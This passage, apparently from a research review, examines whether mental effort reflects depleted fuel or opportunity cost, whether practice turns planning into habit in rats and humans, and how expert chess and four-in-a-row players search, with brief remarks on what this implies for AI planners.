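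The experiment also had no scan from before the work began. The groups differed because glutamate fell in people doing the easy tasks, not because it rose in people doing the hard ones. Möller suggests that the easy tasks, unlike the hard ones, may have become automatic and so needed less from the region. Glutamate is also involved in how cells release energy, so more of it may just mean a more active metabolism. He accepts that a smaller, harmless build-up is possible and finds it plausible that long effort exhausts some other metabolic resource.

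Barakat, Brochard and colleagues (2025), in *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex*, used a more powerful scanner to scan participants before any work, then let them choose repeatedly between a low reward for little effort and a higher reward for more. The mental effort was a 2-back task. In 69 people, levels of glutamate and two other chemicals involved in energy supply in a region near the middle of the frontal lobe predicted how often each person chose the harder mental option. Levels of the same chemicals in the anterior insula, another region linked to effort, did not.

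This is evidence that brain chemistry is related to willingness to think hard. It can't show whether anything builds up over a day, because Barakat and colleagues compared different people at a single time and looked at a different brain region. They tested their predictions on only about 14 people, the fifth of their participants they had set aside.

Hard mental work seems to have effects that outlast it. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* describes a study in which brain activity took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one. But that review calls the glutamate finding an association, and nobody has yet shown that glutamate makes people avoid effort. A substance that builds up over hours also wouldn't explain why people dislike the 4-back task after a few minutes.

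### Effort as a missed opportunity

*An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, by Kurzban and Myers, proposes that the feeling of effort comes from mental estimates of a task's costs and benefits. This explanation doesn't require anything to run out. Some mental processes, such as those that hold information in mind, can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task has the opportunity cost of not using them for another. *When do we experience effort?* quotes a 2013 definition by Kurzban and colleagues of effort as the "conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing a task, especially the opportunity cost.

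Suppose doing the accounts is worth 8 points a minute to someone, and planning a holiday, the best other use of the same mental processes, is worth 5. They should carry on with the accounts. If the remaining receipts are worth only 4 points a minute, or a friend's message raises the value of planning the holiday to 9, they should feel an urge to switch, even though they are still just as able to do the accounts.

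*Feeling the force* describes two predictions that Kurzban and colleagues drew from the theory. The first is that people who work for a fixed reward should become more tired the longer they go on, because they give up more and more for the same reward. The second is that a demanding memory task should feel worse than an easy one, because it leaves less room for daydreaming.

Several findings fit this theory. Otto and colleagues report that larger rewards make people try harder and accept more demanding tasks. They also cite studies in which opportunity costs, measured in various ways, partly explain changes in people's effort, fatigue and boredom. The theory can also explain the mouth-rinsing result if the taste of sugar makes the task seem more rewarding. Schulze and colleagues point out that leaving mental processes idle also wastes an opportunity, which may be why boredom is unpleasant.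 The theory can therefore account for why people choose to do puzzles such as Sudoku.

Christie and Schrater object that theories of this kind include a limit on how much the brain can do at once but not on how long it can keep going. They think such theories can't convincingly explain how fatigue develops over time, or why low blood sugar impairs demanding tasks first. The point about blood sugar is weaker than it looks, because a shortage could impair the brain even if the brain doesn't normally limit effort to save sugar. Fatigue over many hours is a more serious problem for these theories, and it may have causes besides opportunity cost.

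Otto and colleagues raise a problem for the opportunity cost explanation that applies even to a task lasting a few minutes. If someone doing the N-back would otherwise be daydreaming, the daydream is worth the same whether they are doing the 2-back or the 3-back, so the opportunity cost should be the same. But people find the 3-back worse.

The theory can meet this objection if people can divide their capacity. Suppose a full daydream is worth 10 points a minute, that the 2-back leaves 40% of a person's capacity free, and that the 3-back leaves 10%. If the value of a daydream rises in proportion to the free capacity, a person gives up 6 points a minute by doing the 2-back and 9 by doing the 3-back. Kurzban and colleagues assumed this when they predicted that harder tasks would block more daydreaming. The assumption also matches Lieder and Griffiths's formula, which counts how much capacity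 a procedure occupies.

But the answer works only if researchers can say how much capacity each task uses. If their only evidence that the 3-back uses more is that people find it more effortful, they haven't explained why it feels effortful. Otto and colleagues therefore consider the definition of opportunity cost too loose and compare three accounts of what happens in the brain when a task gets harder.

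### Three accounts of the extra effort

The *bottleneck account* adds a reason for the limit on capacity. Brains reuse the same internal representations for different tasks, which makes new tasks easier to learn. Someone who speaks Spanish can use much of it to learn Italian. But someone who has to speak both at the same meeting is likely to mix them up. Even a small overlap between two tasks can ruin performance if the brain tries to do both at once. Doing one at a time prevents this interference. On this account, the limit may be a sensible response to sharing representations rather than the result of too little processing power.

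A 2-back requires more operations on each letter than a 1-back, including updating the order of the letters and suppressing the wrong ones. The brain therefore has to keep other activities out of the shared processes more of the time, and the person gives up more daydreaming. Otto and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, but it fits other evidence. People prefer to avoid switching between tasks that use the same stimuli and responses. When an experiment asked people how much pay they wanted for slightly different versions of the N-back, resisting distracting letters was among the parts that raised the amount most.

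The *information-theoretic account* ties effort to how much a person has to change their beliefs or intended actions. Let p be the probabilities of the possible responses beforehand, and q the probabilities afterwards. The change, which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ q · log₂(q / p), summed over the possible responses.

If a driver turns left at a junction nine days out of ten, settling on a left turn takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, while a right turn takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. Following a habit is therefore easier than overriding it. In the N-back task, people judge whether each item matches the one N steps earlier. They have the same two answers whatever the value of N, so the extra effort at higher N has to come from updating a longer sequence in memory.

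The formula gives 3.3 bits whether the driver compares three routes or follows a diversion sign, because the driver ends up turning right in both cases. To explain why comparing routes takes more effort, researchers would also have to count the changes in the driver's beliefs leading up to the decision.

The *network control account* explains mental effort by how the brain is wired. Given a network's connections, engineers can calculate how strong an input they need to steer it from one pattern of activity to another. In this account, automatic processes correspond to patterns the brain reaches easily, and controlled processes to patterns that need a strong input. Using scans of the brain's connections, researchers have found that regions associated with control are well placed to move the brain into patterns that are hard to reach, while the default mode network, which is more active at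 rest, is well placed to move it into easy ones. On this account, a 2-back feels harder because it requires less stable patterns of activity, which take more input to reach and hold.

A simple version of this account doesn't easily explain *flow*, the absorbed state in which people concentrate intensely without much sense of effort. Otto and colleagues describe a revised version in which people feel the gap between the energy they put in and the progress they notice. Someone in flow sees constant progress, while someone stuck on a 3-back memory task puts in a lot of energy and notices little progress.

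The information-theoretic and network control accounts both trace effort to the brain's use of energy. A brain could economise on energy even when it has plenty, so these accounts don't revive the idea that effort depletes a limited supply. Otto and colleagues cite experiments on flies and mice in which removing a restriction on energy production in memory circuits improved the animals' long-term memory. This suggests that evolution kept some mental performance below what the cells could support. But the experiments concerned memory and don't show that people feel effort in order to save energy.

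### What would separate them

The N-back alone can't distinguish between the accounts. Otto and colleagues trained small artificial neural networks to do a 1-back or a 2-back while processing distracting inputs. They then used the networks' activity before and after each item to calculate a version of the cost each account proposes. All three costs were higher for the 2-back, so people's preference for the 1-back supports the accounts equally.

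Some of their other predictions differ:

| Account | How to estimate the cost from brain activity | Does holding information or updating it take more effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | How much distractions could disturb the response, compared with how clearly activity separates the possible responses | Holding |
| Information-theoretic | How far the probabilities of different activity patterns change when an item appears | Updating |
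| Network control | How much input the brain's connections require to reach and maintain the pattern | Both take effort |

Given the choice, people prefer a task with frequent updating to one that requires holding the same information for longer. This favours the bottleneck account over the information-theoretic one, at least for memory tasks. The network control account can explain the result if holding information takes more input than replacing it, but researchers would need to calculate this beforehand.

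A more demanding test would record brain activity at several levels of a task, estimate the cost under each account, and check which estimate best predicts the effort each person reports. It should also include tasks for which the accounts give different estimates. For example, researchers could keep the amount of new information constant but make the distractions more similar to the task. Bottleneck theory predicts that this would increase effort, while a simple information cost would not change.

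Another test would keep the task the same and change what else a person could be doing. If someone finds a 2-back task more effortful when there is an interesting conversation nearby, part of that effort must come from having the alternative. The conversation would have to be easy to ignore, since otherwise it might just make the task harder. The opportunity-cost studies that Otto and colleagues cite suggest that alternatives do have this effect. But the accounts may overlap. Under some assumptions, the input needed to steer a network equals the information cost of the corresponding change in belief, so no experiment could separate those two accounts in every case.

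### Priority or fuel

The evidence is strongest against a fuel that runs out within minutes, and it gives more support to competition for shared capacity than to any known by-product. If competition is the main reason effort feels bad, people would hold back from planning when the same mental processes could be put to better use, and more glucose would make little difference. They would still be able to plan, and would do so when planning mattered more than the alternatives.

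A system with spare capacity might then feel no such pressure, but only if the spare capacity can work separately. In the simulations by Otto and colleagues, the 2-back network was more open to interference because it had too few units to shield the task from distractions, so more units might have helped. But a larger system that used the same representations for everything could suffer the same interference, and sharing them might still be useful because it helps the system learn.

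An AI system that works on one problem at a time, on hardware reserved for that problem, may have no other use for its capacity. In that case, people's dislike of effort is poor evidence that the system would avoid deliberation. Developers could create a similar pressure against deliberation by penalizing each step or by making several tasks compete for the same computation. The strength of that pressure would depend on the size of the penalty or the value of the competing tasks, not on any drawback inherent in thinking.

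## Whether practice turns planning into habit

Planning takes up mental capacity that people could use for something else, and practice reduces the need to plan. But if practice leaves the ability to plan intact, speed pressure may not prevent search as hoped, because a system could go back to searching whenever its fast response stopped working.

### Overtrained rats

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson began in the early 1980s. Rats trained for a moderate time to press a lever for food pressed less after the experimenters made the food worthless to them, but rats trained for much longer kept pressing. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) credit Dickinson and his colleagues with first showing that long training induces habits.

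Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rats remain more sensitive to the value of the food when it depends on how many times they press the lever than when it becomes available after a certain time. Having a choice can also keep them goal-directed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) describes an experiment in which rats had long training with two levers, one for food pellets and one for sugar solution, and worked equally hard for both. After the experimenters paired one of these foods with illness, the rats favoured the lever for the other food from the start of the test. Rafei and colleagues add that laboratories have had trouble reproducing the effect of overtraining in both rodents and people.

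Rats also seem to deliberate less as they gain experience. At a fork in a maze, a rat often pauses and turns its head from one path to the other before choosing. Many researchers interpret this pausing as a sign of planning, and it becomes much rarer with long training. This shows that practised rats do less of whatever the pausing reflects, but they might still be able to do it.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025) reports that damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts goal-directed learning but leaves habit formation intact, while damage to another part does the reverse. If habits and goal-directed actions depend on partly separate circuits, a new habit need not overwrite the circuit that previously controlled the behavior.

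### Control by the less uncertain system

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation of why practice shifts control. Their model has a model-free system, which produces habits, and a model-based system, which plans. It works as follows:

1. The model-free system stores a value for each action. After each attempt, it moves this value part of the way towards the reward that followed.
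2. The model-based system stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth. It calculates the value of an action by searching through the possible consequences.
3. Each system also estimates how uncertain its value is.
4. The value from the less uncertain system guides the choice.

Suppose a rat earns food worth 1 each time it presses a lever, and each press closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value of pressing and the reward. Starting from zero, the stored value is 0.1 after one press, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after forty. If the food then becomes poisonous while the rat is away from the lever, the model-based system's value for pressing falls at once, but the stored value stays at 0.99 because only further presses can change it.

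Early in training, planning is less uncertain than the stored values because it makes better use of a few experiences. The stored values become more reliable with practice, while planning eventually stops improving because the animal can't search every possible consequence. Daw and his colleagues represented this limit by adding a fixed amount of noise to the planner's estimates. If the planner's typical error never falls below 2, and the error in the stored values falls from 8 to 1, control passes to habit once the stored values' error drops below 2.

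In this model, planning continues even after practice has made behaviour habitual, because both systems have to calculate their values before the comparison. An animal therefore acts from habit because the stored value is more reliable, and saves no computation by doing so. Keramati and colleagues object that practice should then leave response times unchanged. But people respond faster as they practise a new movement, and their brain activity shifts from the prefrontal cortex and caudate, which are associated with planning, to motor areas and the putamen.

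### Deliberating only when it is worth the wait

Keramati and colleagues changed the rule so that an animal searches only when the likely improvement justifies the delay. It deliberates about an action a if

VPI(a) > R̄ × τ

where VPI(a) is the *value of perfect information* about the action, R̄ is the average reward the animal earns per unit of time, and τ is the time that deliberation takes. The right-hand side is the opportunity cost of the delay, since the animal could have spent that time earning rewards by habit.

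To make this value calculable, the habit system in this model stores a range of possible values for each action, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. Let q be the action's true value, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be the average stored values of the actions that look best and second best. Then

VPI(a) = 𝔼[max(0, Q₂ − q)] if a looks best, and 𝔼[max(0, q − Q₁)] if it doesn't,

where 𝔼 is the average over the possible values of q. All these quantities come from the habit system, so the animal doesn't have to search in order to decide whether to search.

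Suppose that pressing a lever has an average stored value of 6, and that the only alternative is worth 4. Early in training, pressing is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. Half the time, deliberation would reveal that it is worth 2, and the rat would gain 2 by choosing the alternative, so deliberation gains 1 on average. If the rat earns 0.1 units of reward a second and takes two seconds to deliberate, it loses only 0.2 through the delay. After long training, the rat has narrowed the possible values of pressing to 7 and 5. Both are better than 4, so deliberation can't change the choice and gains nothing. The rat also loses more through the delay, perhaps 0.4, because it earns rewards faster with practice.

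Now suppose there are two levers, each of which could be worth 7 or 5. Half the time, deliberating about one lever would reveal a value of 5, and the rat would gain 1 on average by switching to the other. The information is therefore worth 0.5, which is still more than 0.4, so the rat keeps deliberating. This explains why rats trained for a long time with two equally attractive levers remain sensitive to devaluation. The explanation depends on some uncertainty remaining, which the model ensures by making the habit system forget old experiences.

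Keramati and colleagues simulated the classic experiment with 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, deliberation was still worthwhile, and devaluation immediately reduced the probability of pressing to 50%, the same as for the alternative. With 240 trials, deliberation stopped after about 100, and pressing didn't change sharply when the food lost its value. But deliberation later resumed. Because the test provided no food, the average reward fell towards zero, so waiting meant giving up less reward. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, which made information more valuable. Once the information was worth more than the reward lost by waiting, the simulated animals began to plan again and stopped favouring the lever.

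Dickinson had offered a different explanation, in which an animal stays goal-directed only while it experiences a link between how often it acts and how much reward it gets. A rat that always presses at the same high rate no longer experiences this link, whereas a rat that alternates between two levers does. The three theories make different predictions about behaviour after long training:

| What the animal can do | Dickinson | Daw, Niv and Dayan | Keramati and colleagues |
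|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions with different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions with the same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions with outcomes of very different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

Experiments supported the predictions in the first two rows, where the theories agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no tests of the other two.

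Their rule does fit some human response times. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error when to touch a screen. They responded more slowly while working out the task's rule, sped up once they knew it, and slowed down again after the experimenters reversed it. The movement took the same time throughout, so general hesitation is unlikely to explain the slower responses.

The rule is less convincing when people learn something without experiencing it. It assumes that planning gives perfect information and that the choice to plan depends only on what the habit system has stored. Hearing that a road has closed doesn't change the stored value of the usual route, so under this rule a person with a strong habit would carry on as before, like the professor who walks to a door he knows is closed. In most laboratory experiments, however, people stop working for an outcome soon after they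 hear that it has lost its value.

### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported an experiment on overtraining in which 31 people in a brain scanner pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such an effect five times between 2011 and 2016, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. The table's last column gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times better the results fit the hypothesis that practice made no difference to flexibility than the hypothesis that it did. A figure below 1 favours the hypothesis that practice made a difference.

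| What people worked for | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture | 4.04 |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses in one day | About 8,600 presses over three days | 3.96 |
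| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses in one day | About 11,400 presses over three days | 3.71 |

The results of the noise experiment slightly favoured an effect of more practice, but the people with 96 trials were no more habitual than those with four. Participants generally adjusted their responses well. In the shock experiment, after the researchers disconnected the wires to one wrist, responses to that wrist's warning signal fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the other signal.

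The Amsterdam participants also took a faster test, in which each picture disappeared after 0.8 seconds. They had 27 chances to respond for each snack, and on average pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The length of training made no significant difference. However, people with three days of training agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to do so. Practice may therefore have made the task feel more automatic without making people less flexible, although only one of the four questions about automaticity showed a clear difference.

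These failures don't show that practice never produces habits in people. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. The participants in de Wit and colleagues' own experiments also had nothing to distract them from the task. The devaluation test may mostly measure how well people plan. In the studies de Wit and colleagues cite, people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, while reliance on model-free learning didn't predict how well they adjusted.

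In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues published a repeat of the snack experiment, run in several laboratories. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, one and three days of training again led to similar reductions in pressing for the unwanted snack. But in an unplanned analysis, Pool's team sorted participants by their behaviour and found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted their pressing. The team suggested that one day of training was enough to create as strong a habit as the task could produce. Rani Gera and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023 after running the experiment in a scanner. Their result also makes it less likely that the stress of lying in a scanner explains Tricomi's finding.

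Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' experiment with money instead of food counts against the idea that one day of training is enough. The 107 participants trained for one or three days, and the amount of training again had no significant effect on how much they adjusted. About 66% clearly changed their behaviour, and even the others mostly adjusted a little. Clear change was more common after three days of training (77%) than after one (56%), the opposite of what a habit should produce. The extra practice may have helped people understand the task.

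Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. People whose liking for the snack had fallen less tended to reduce their pressing less, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Correlations this small leave most of the differences between people unexplained, so faulty devaluation is probably only part of the reason for the apparent habits.

Another method is to keep the reward's value the same and change how people get it. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did this in three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. During training, pressing a key gave participants a 60% chance of winning coins each second, while doing nothing won nothing. In the test, pressing still gave a 60% chance, but doing nothing now gave a 90% chance. Over a two-minute block, a person who stopped pressing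 would win about 108 times, compared with about 72 for someone who pressed every second.

Each participant practised four times as much with one on-screen shape as with another. In the first experiment, people pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during training. In the test, this fell to 38% for the more practised shape and 36% for the less practised one. The figures were 62% and 63% in the second experiment, and 40% and 38% in the third. Participants differed widely in whether they recognised that pressing had become counterproductive, so those who persisted may have misunderstood the new situation. Even so, a strong effect of practice should have produced a larger difference between the shapes.

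### Habits that appear when time is short

People had plenty of time to override a habit in all these experiments except the avoidance tasks and the tests with briefly shown pictures. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues introduced a different method, which controls how long people have to prepare each response. Participants hear a series of evenly spaced tones and must press a key on the last one. A picture showing which key to press appears at an unpredictable moment before the last tone, sometimes only a fraction of a second before it.

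*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment in which one group practised matching four pictures with four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, while another practised for only about 40 trials. Everyone then learned a new version in which two pictures had swapped keys. When time was short, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often. When people had more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the groups no longer differed.

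This is some of the clearest evidence that practice can leave a more flexible response intact. People who made the old response when rushed could make the new one when they had slightly more time. Hardwick and his colleagues concluded that a habit may be active even when behaviour looks entirely goal-directed. Other researchers have since replicated the main finding that habits appear when people have little time to prepare.

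Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to respond at the moment a tone sounds. Oh and Collins therefore designed a task with no strict deadline that would encourage people to relax their control. Participants moved a figure through a small maze in three steps and had to press a particular key at each step. One group practised for 200 trials and the other for 600. Both then learned that two of the keys swapped when the figure was blue instead of orange. In the test, orange and blue trials appeared in random order, and participants could see the colour only at the first step. At the last step, they had three seconds to respond and could correct themselves as often as they liked.

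Early errors in the group with 600 practice trials were more often presses of the well-practised keys. This difference appeared between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds and had largely disappeared by the last second. The groups were about equally accurate overall, so extra practice affected which mistakes people made more than how many they made. Across seven versions of the task, the effect was reliable only in those with features that made careful control harder. Oh and Collins also found that people were more accurate in their last response than in their first, which shows that they often corrected themselves.

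Practice can also make people slower to change their response. Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, trained 33 people over three days to choose the more valuable reward for each of four pictures. Two of the pictures appeared 3.5 times as often as the others. When the better reward became worthless, people had to switch to a key that earned a few points. They could still do so, but switching reduced their speed and accuracy more for the well-practised pictures.

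During training, the posterior putamen was more active for well-practised responses, while the caudate and prefrontal regions were more active for less practised ones. This resembles the shift that Keramati and colleagues describe. People with more putamen activity also tended to slow down more when they switched, but this correlation wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of brain regions that Michiels and colleagues tested.

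### Why different tests disagree

If a habit is simply a fast response that slower planning can override, limiting preparation time should also expose habits in a devaluation test. Rafei and colleagues tested this with two groups of just under 30 people. Both groups completed 1,440 trials over six days, in which they learned whether a fictional character should phone or cycle to each of four organisations. One group then learned that the character was bored with one of the outcomes, and had to stop responding to the two organisations that led to it. The other group learned that two organisations had swapped their preferred methods of contact. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

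In the group that had to swap responses, the old response became 28 percentage points less common as preparation time increased. In the devaluation group, people withheld their response about 83% of the time even when they were most rushed. Their responses for the unwanted outcome rose slightly with more time, largely because two participants did the opposite of what they were instructed to do.

When rushed, people in the devaluation group also withheld more responses that still earned a valuable outcome, which could hide a habit. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated an index that allowed for this tendency, with zero meaning perfect adjustment. With more preparation time, the index fell from 0.50 to about 0.10 in the swapping group, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in the devaluation group. Both results fit the idea that extra time helps people override habits, but the test that required a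 new response was much more sensitive. Withholding a response may be easier than choosing a different one. The study had no group with little practice, so some of the errors at short preparation times may have come from haste instead of habit.

Habits don't always control choices made under time pressure. In a task that Frölich and colleagues developed, people pressed keys as targets appeared in four positions on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In some blocks the targets repeated the same 12-step sequence, although nobody told the participants. On about 15% of trials two targets appeared, and participants had to choose between them. They favoured the target that came next in the sequence, especially if they had learned the sequence better.

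Wagner, Frölich and colleagues tested 60 people on a revised version of the task in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026). One target in each pair gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and participants knew which positions were better. They chose the better target 84.7% of the time overall. The learned sequence helped them when it pointed to the better target and hindered them when it pointed to the worse one.

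Wagner and colleagues compared models in which the sequence's influence was fixed with models in which people could adjust it. For 30 participants, there was substantial evidence that the influence changed when the sequence conflicted with the goal. There was substantial evidence for a fixed influence in only seven. The response times suggest that people already leaned towards the better target when the sequence led there, but had to resolve a conflict when it didn't. At least some people can therefore, within about half a second, use a habit when it serves their goal and weaken it when it doesn't.

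They may not have planned in that time, because remembering which of two positions gives the larger reward requires hardly any search. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people may have detected the conflict quickly and automatically. Their participants also learned the sequence over two days, much less time than most everyday habits take to form.

### Whether planning survives practice

The human evidence mostly suggests that practice adds a faster response without removing goal-directed control. People returned to their goals when they had more time, corrected their first responses, or switched successfully after a delay. The rats that kept pressing for worthless food are harder to interpret, because they may have lost the ability to adjust or may not have used it. Both computational models can explain this behaviour without assuming that practice removes planning.

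One result from Rafei and colleagues suggests that planning could still deteriorate if people forget what their actions lead to, even if their general ability to plan is intact. Participants correctly identified the outcome linked to each organisation 93% of the time at the start of training, but 79% of the time by the seventh session. They had practised the correct responses hundreds of times and could give them without thinking about the outcomes. But without a comparison group that practised less, it isn't clear whether practice caused the forgetting or people would have forgotten as much over the same period anyway.

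The experiments are also better evidence about simple goal-directed actions than about search. Participants usually had to recall a new rule or remember which of two outcomes they wanted. No test required them to compare long sequences of actions after days of practice, so lookahead may fade more easily than the ability to withhold a response.

These findings are also hard to apply to AI systems because participants kept using their ability to plan outside the experiment. A network trained only on the practised task would not get that outside practice. The results therefore better support the claim that a general-purpose planner stays able to plan as it gains habits than the claim that a system with one narrow, repetitive job would.

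## Whether expert players search less or search better

The experiments on habit rarely required people to look more than one action ahead. Board games do, and strong players have practised for years, so board games are a better test of whether long practice replaces search. A master's ability to recognise good moves might replace looking ahead or make it more efficient.

### The case for recognition

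In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while choosing a move. World-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts did, but they turned to the promising ones much sooner. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, recalls de Groot's comment that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before moving.

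Skilled players can also look at a position for a few seconds and then recall it almost perfectly. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon explained this with *chunks*, groups of pieces that often occur together, such as a castled king behind its pawns. A player who has seen such a group many times can remember it as one item. The group also brings typical moves to mind, so a master can usually choose a good move with only moderate look-ahead, as *Expert Chess Memory* explains.

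Later work changed some of the details. Masters turned out to use much larger chunks than the one master in the 1973 study, so Gobet and Simon added *templates*, which are large remembered patterns with slots for the pieces that vary from game to game. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) also found that stronger players remember more even when the pieces are placed at random, perhaps because a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance.

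Gobet and Simon also studied actual play, since remembering a position is different from choosing a move. They looked at matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played four to eight members of a national team at once, which left him much less time for each move. Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. Kasparov's median performance was 2682 in a tally that included four later matches. Gobet and Simon considered the loss of quality small and concluded that recognition mattered more than search. But a drop of 100 points would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to around tenth. He could also still look ahead on each board, though for less time.

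### The case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding denied that recognition was important. Drawing on how computers play chess, he argued that skill comes from search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions. He also cited experiments designed to disrupt search but leave recognition intact, which seemed to affect experts more than novices. In their reply, *Pattern recognition makes search possible*, Gobet and Simon accepted that Chase and Simon's original theory had underestimated the size of chunks, but objected that Holding had misunderstood its purpose. The theory was that players recognise patterns at every step of the search, including in the positions they imagine, not that masters recognise a move and then stop thinking.

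Attempts to measure how much experts search have given mixed results. Neil Charness's think-aloud studies suggested that experts generally look further ahead, but he also found that strong players sometimes choose the best move in under ten seconds with minimal search. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, reported in the Chess.com article *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, masters rated about 2200 examined 52 positions when solving tactical problems, while international masters and grandmasters examined 23. Search may therefore increase with skill up to a point and then fall, at least in positions where the best players find the answer early. People thinking aloud may also leave out some of what they consider, especially the parts that happen quickly.

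### Taking time away

If search takes time and recognition doesn't, a short time limit should interfere mostly with search. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, applied this idea to blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. If differences in skill come largely from fast processes, players' blitz results should correlate closely with their overall ratings. Blitz should also narrow the differences between players, but less among stronger ones. Tournament results supported both predictions. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, even though players had less than 5% of the normal time.

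That is a correlation of 0.9, but a correlation doesn't measure how much worse everyone played in blitz. If three players rated 2400, 2200 and 2000 each played 300 points worse, their blitz performance would still correlate perfectly with their ratings. The players who search best in three minutes may also search best in five seconds. Burns's result is therefore good evidence that whatever distinguishes strong players works quickly, but it doesn't establish that this is recognition rather than fast search.

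In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) used games from an online server and world championship matches to test whether strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do. As time limits became tighter, rating differences predicted results less well. This suggests that slow processes are at least as important to strong players as to weak ones.

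In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to find blunders by top grandmasters, usually defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the best move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves with about three minutes a move, and 6.85 with less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst considered this increase substantial and took it as evidence for search. Gobet replied that the players had lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time but made only 36.5% more blunders, which could equally support recognition. He conceded that nobody could settle the matter without knowing how large an increase each theory predicted. The computer also missed small errors, which may decide more games at this level than blunders do.

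The same grandmasters also played rapid games without seeing the board. They made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, not reliably more than in rapid games where they could see it. They may have played more cautiously without the board, but the result still shows how well they can follow a position in their heads, which looking ahead requires.

A more precise test compares moves in a single position at different time limits. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues found two positions that had come up thousands of times on Lichess. In one, the move that looked best at first was also best after a deep search. In the other, a deep search led to a different move, which raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players thought for longer in both positions when they had more time, but their moves improved only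 in the position where search could help. Weaker players improved the most. Stronger players already chose good moves in the fastest games, but they also improved with more time.

This fits the search view, although strong players' smaller improvement could come from either recognising the move or searching faster. The result covers only two positions, and people choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ from those who prefer fast ones. Comparing fast moves with slow ones would be much less informative, because players may think longest about the positions they find hardest. That could explain why Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) found that professional players' faster moves tended to be better.

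### Four in a row

A strong move doesn't show how the player found it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 recent groups of chess studies and did not count good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead. It also found that researchers had studied explicit planning less than how players evaluate positions and choose moves. To estimate how far people look ahead, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is easy to learn but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

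Their model of a player chooses a move as follows:

1. It ignores some patterns on the board at random, to represent lapses of attention.
2. It scores the position after each possible move. It counts patterns such as two or three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, multiplies each count by a weight, and subtracts the total for the opponent. It also favours central squares and adds some random noise.
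3. It discards, or *prunes*, any move that scores far below the best one.
4. It looks one step further along the sequence that currently seems best for both players, updates the scores, and repeats the process. After each round there is a fixed chance that it stops.
5. It plays the move with the highest updated score.

Suppose black has two possible moves, which score 2.3 and 1.8. The model starts with the move that scores 2.3. White has three replies to it, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the move's score drops to 0.3 and the model searches the other move next. This is best-first search, which also fitted many participants' clicks in the game with the spider.

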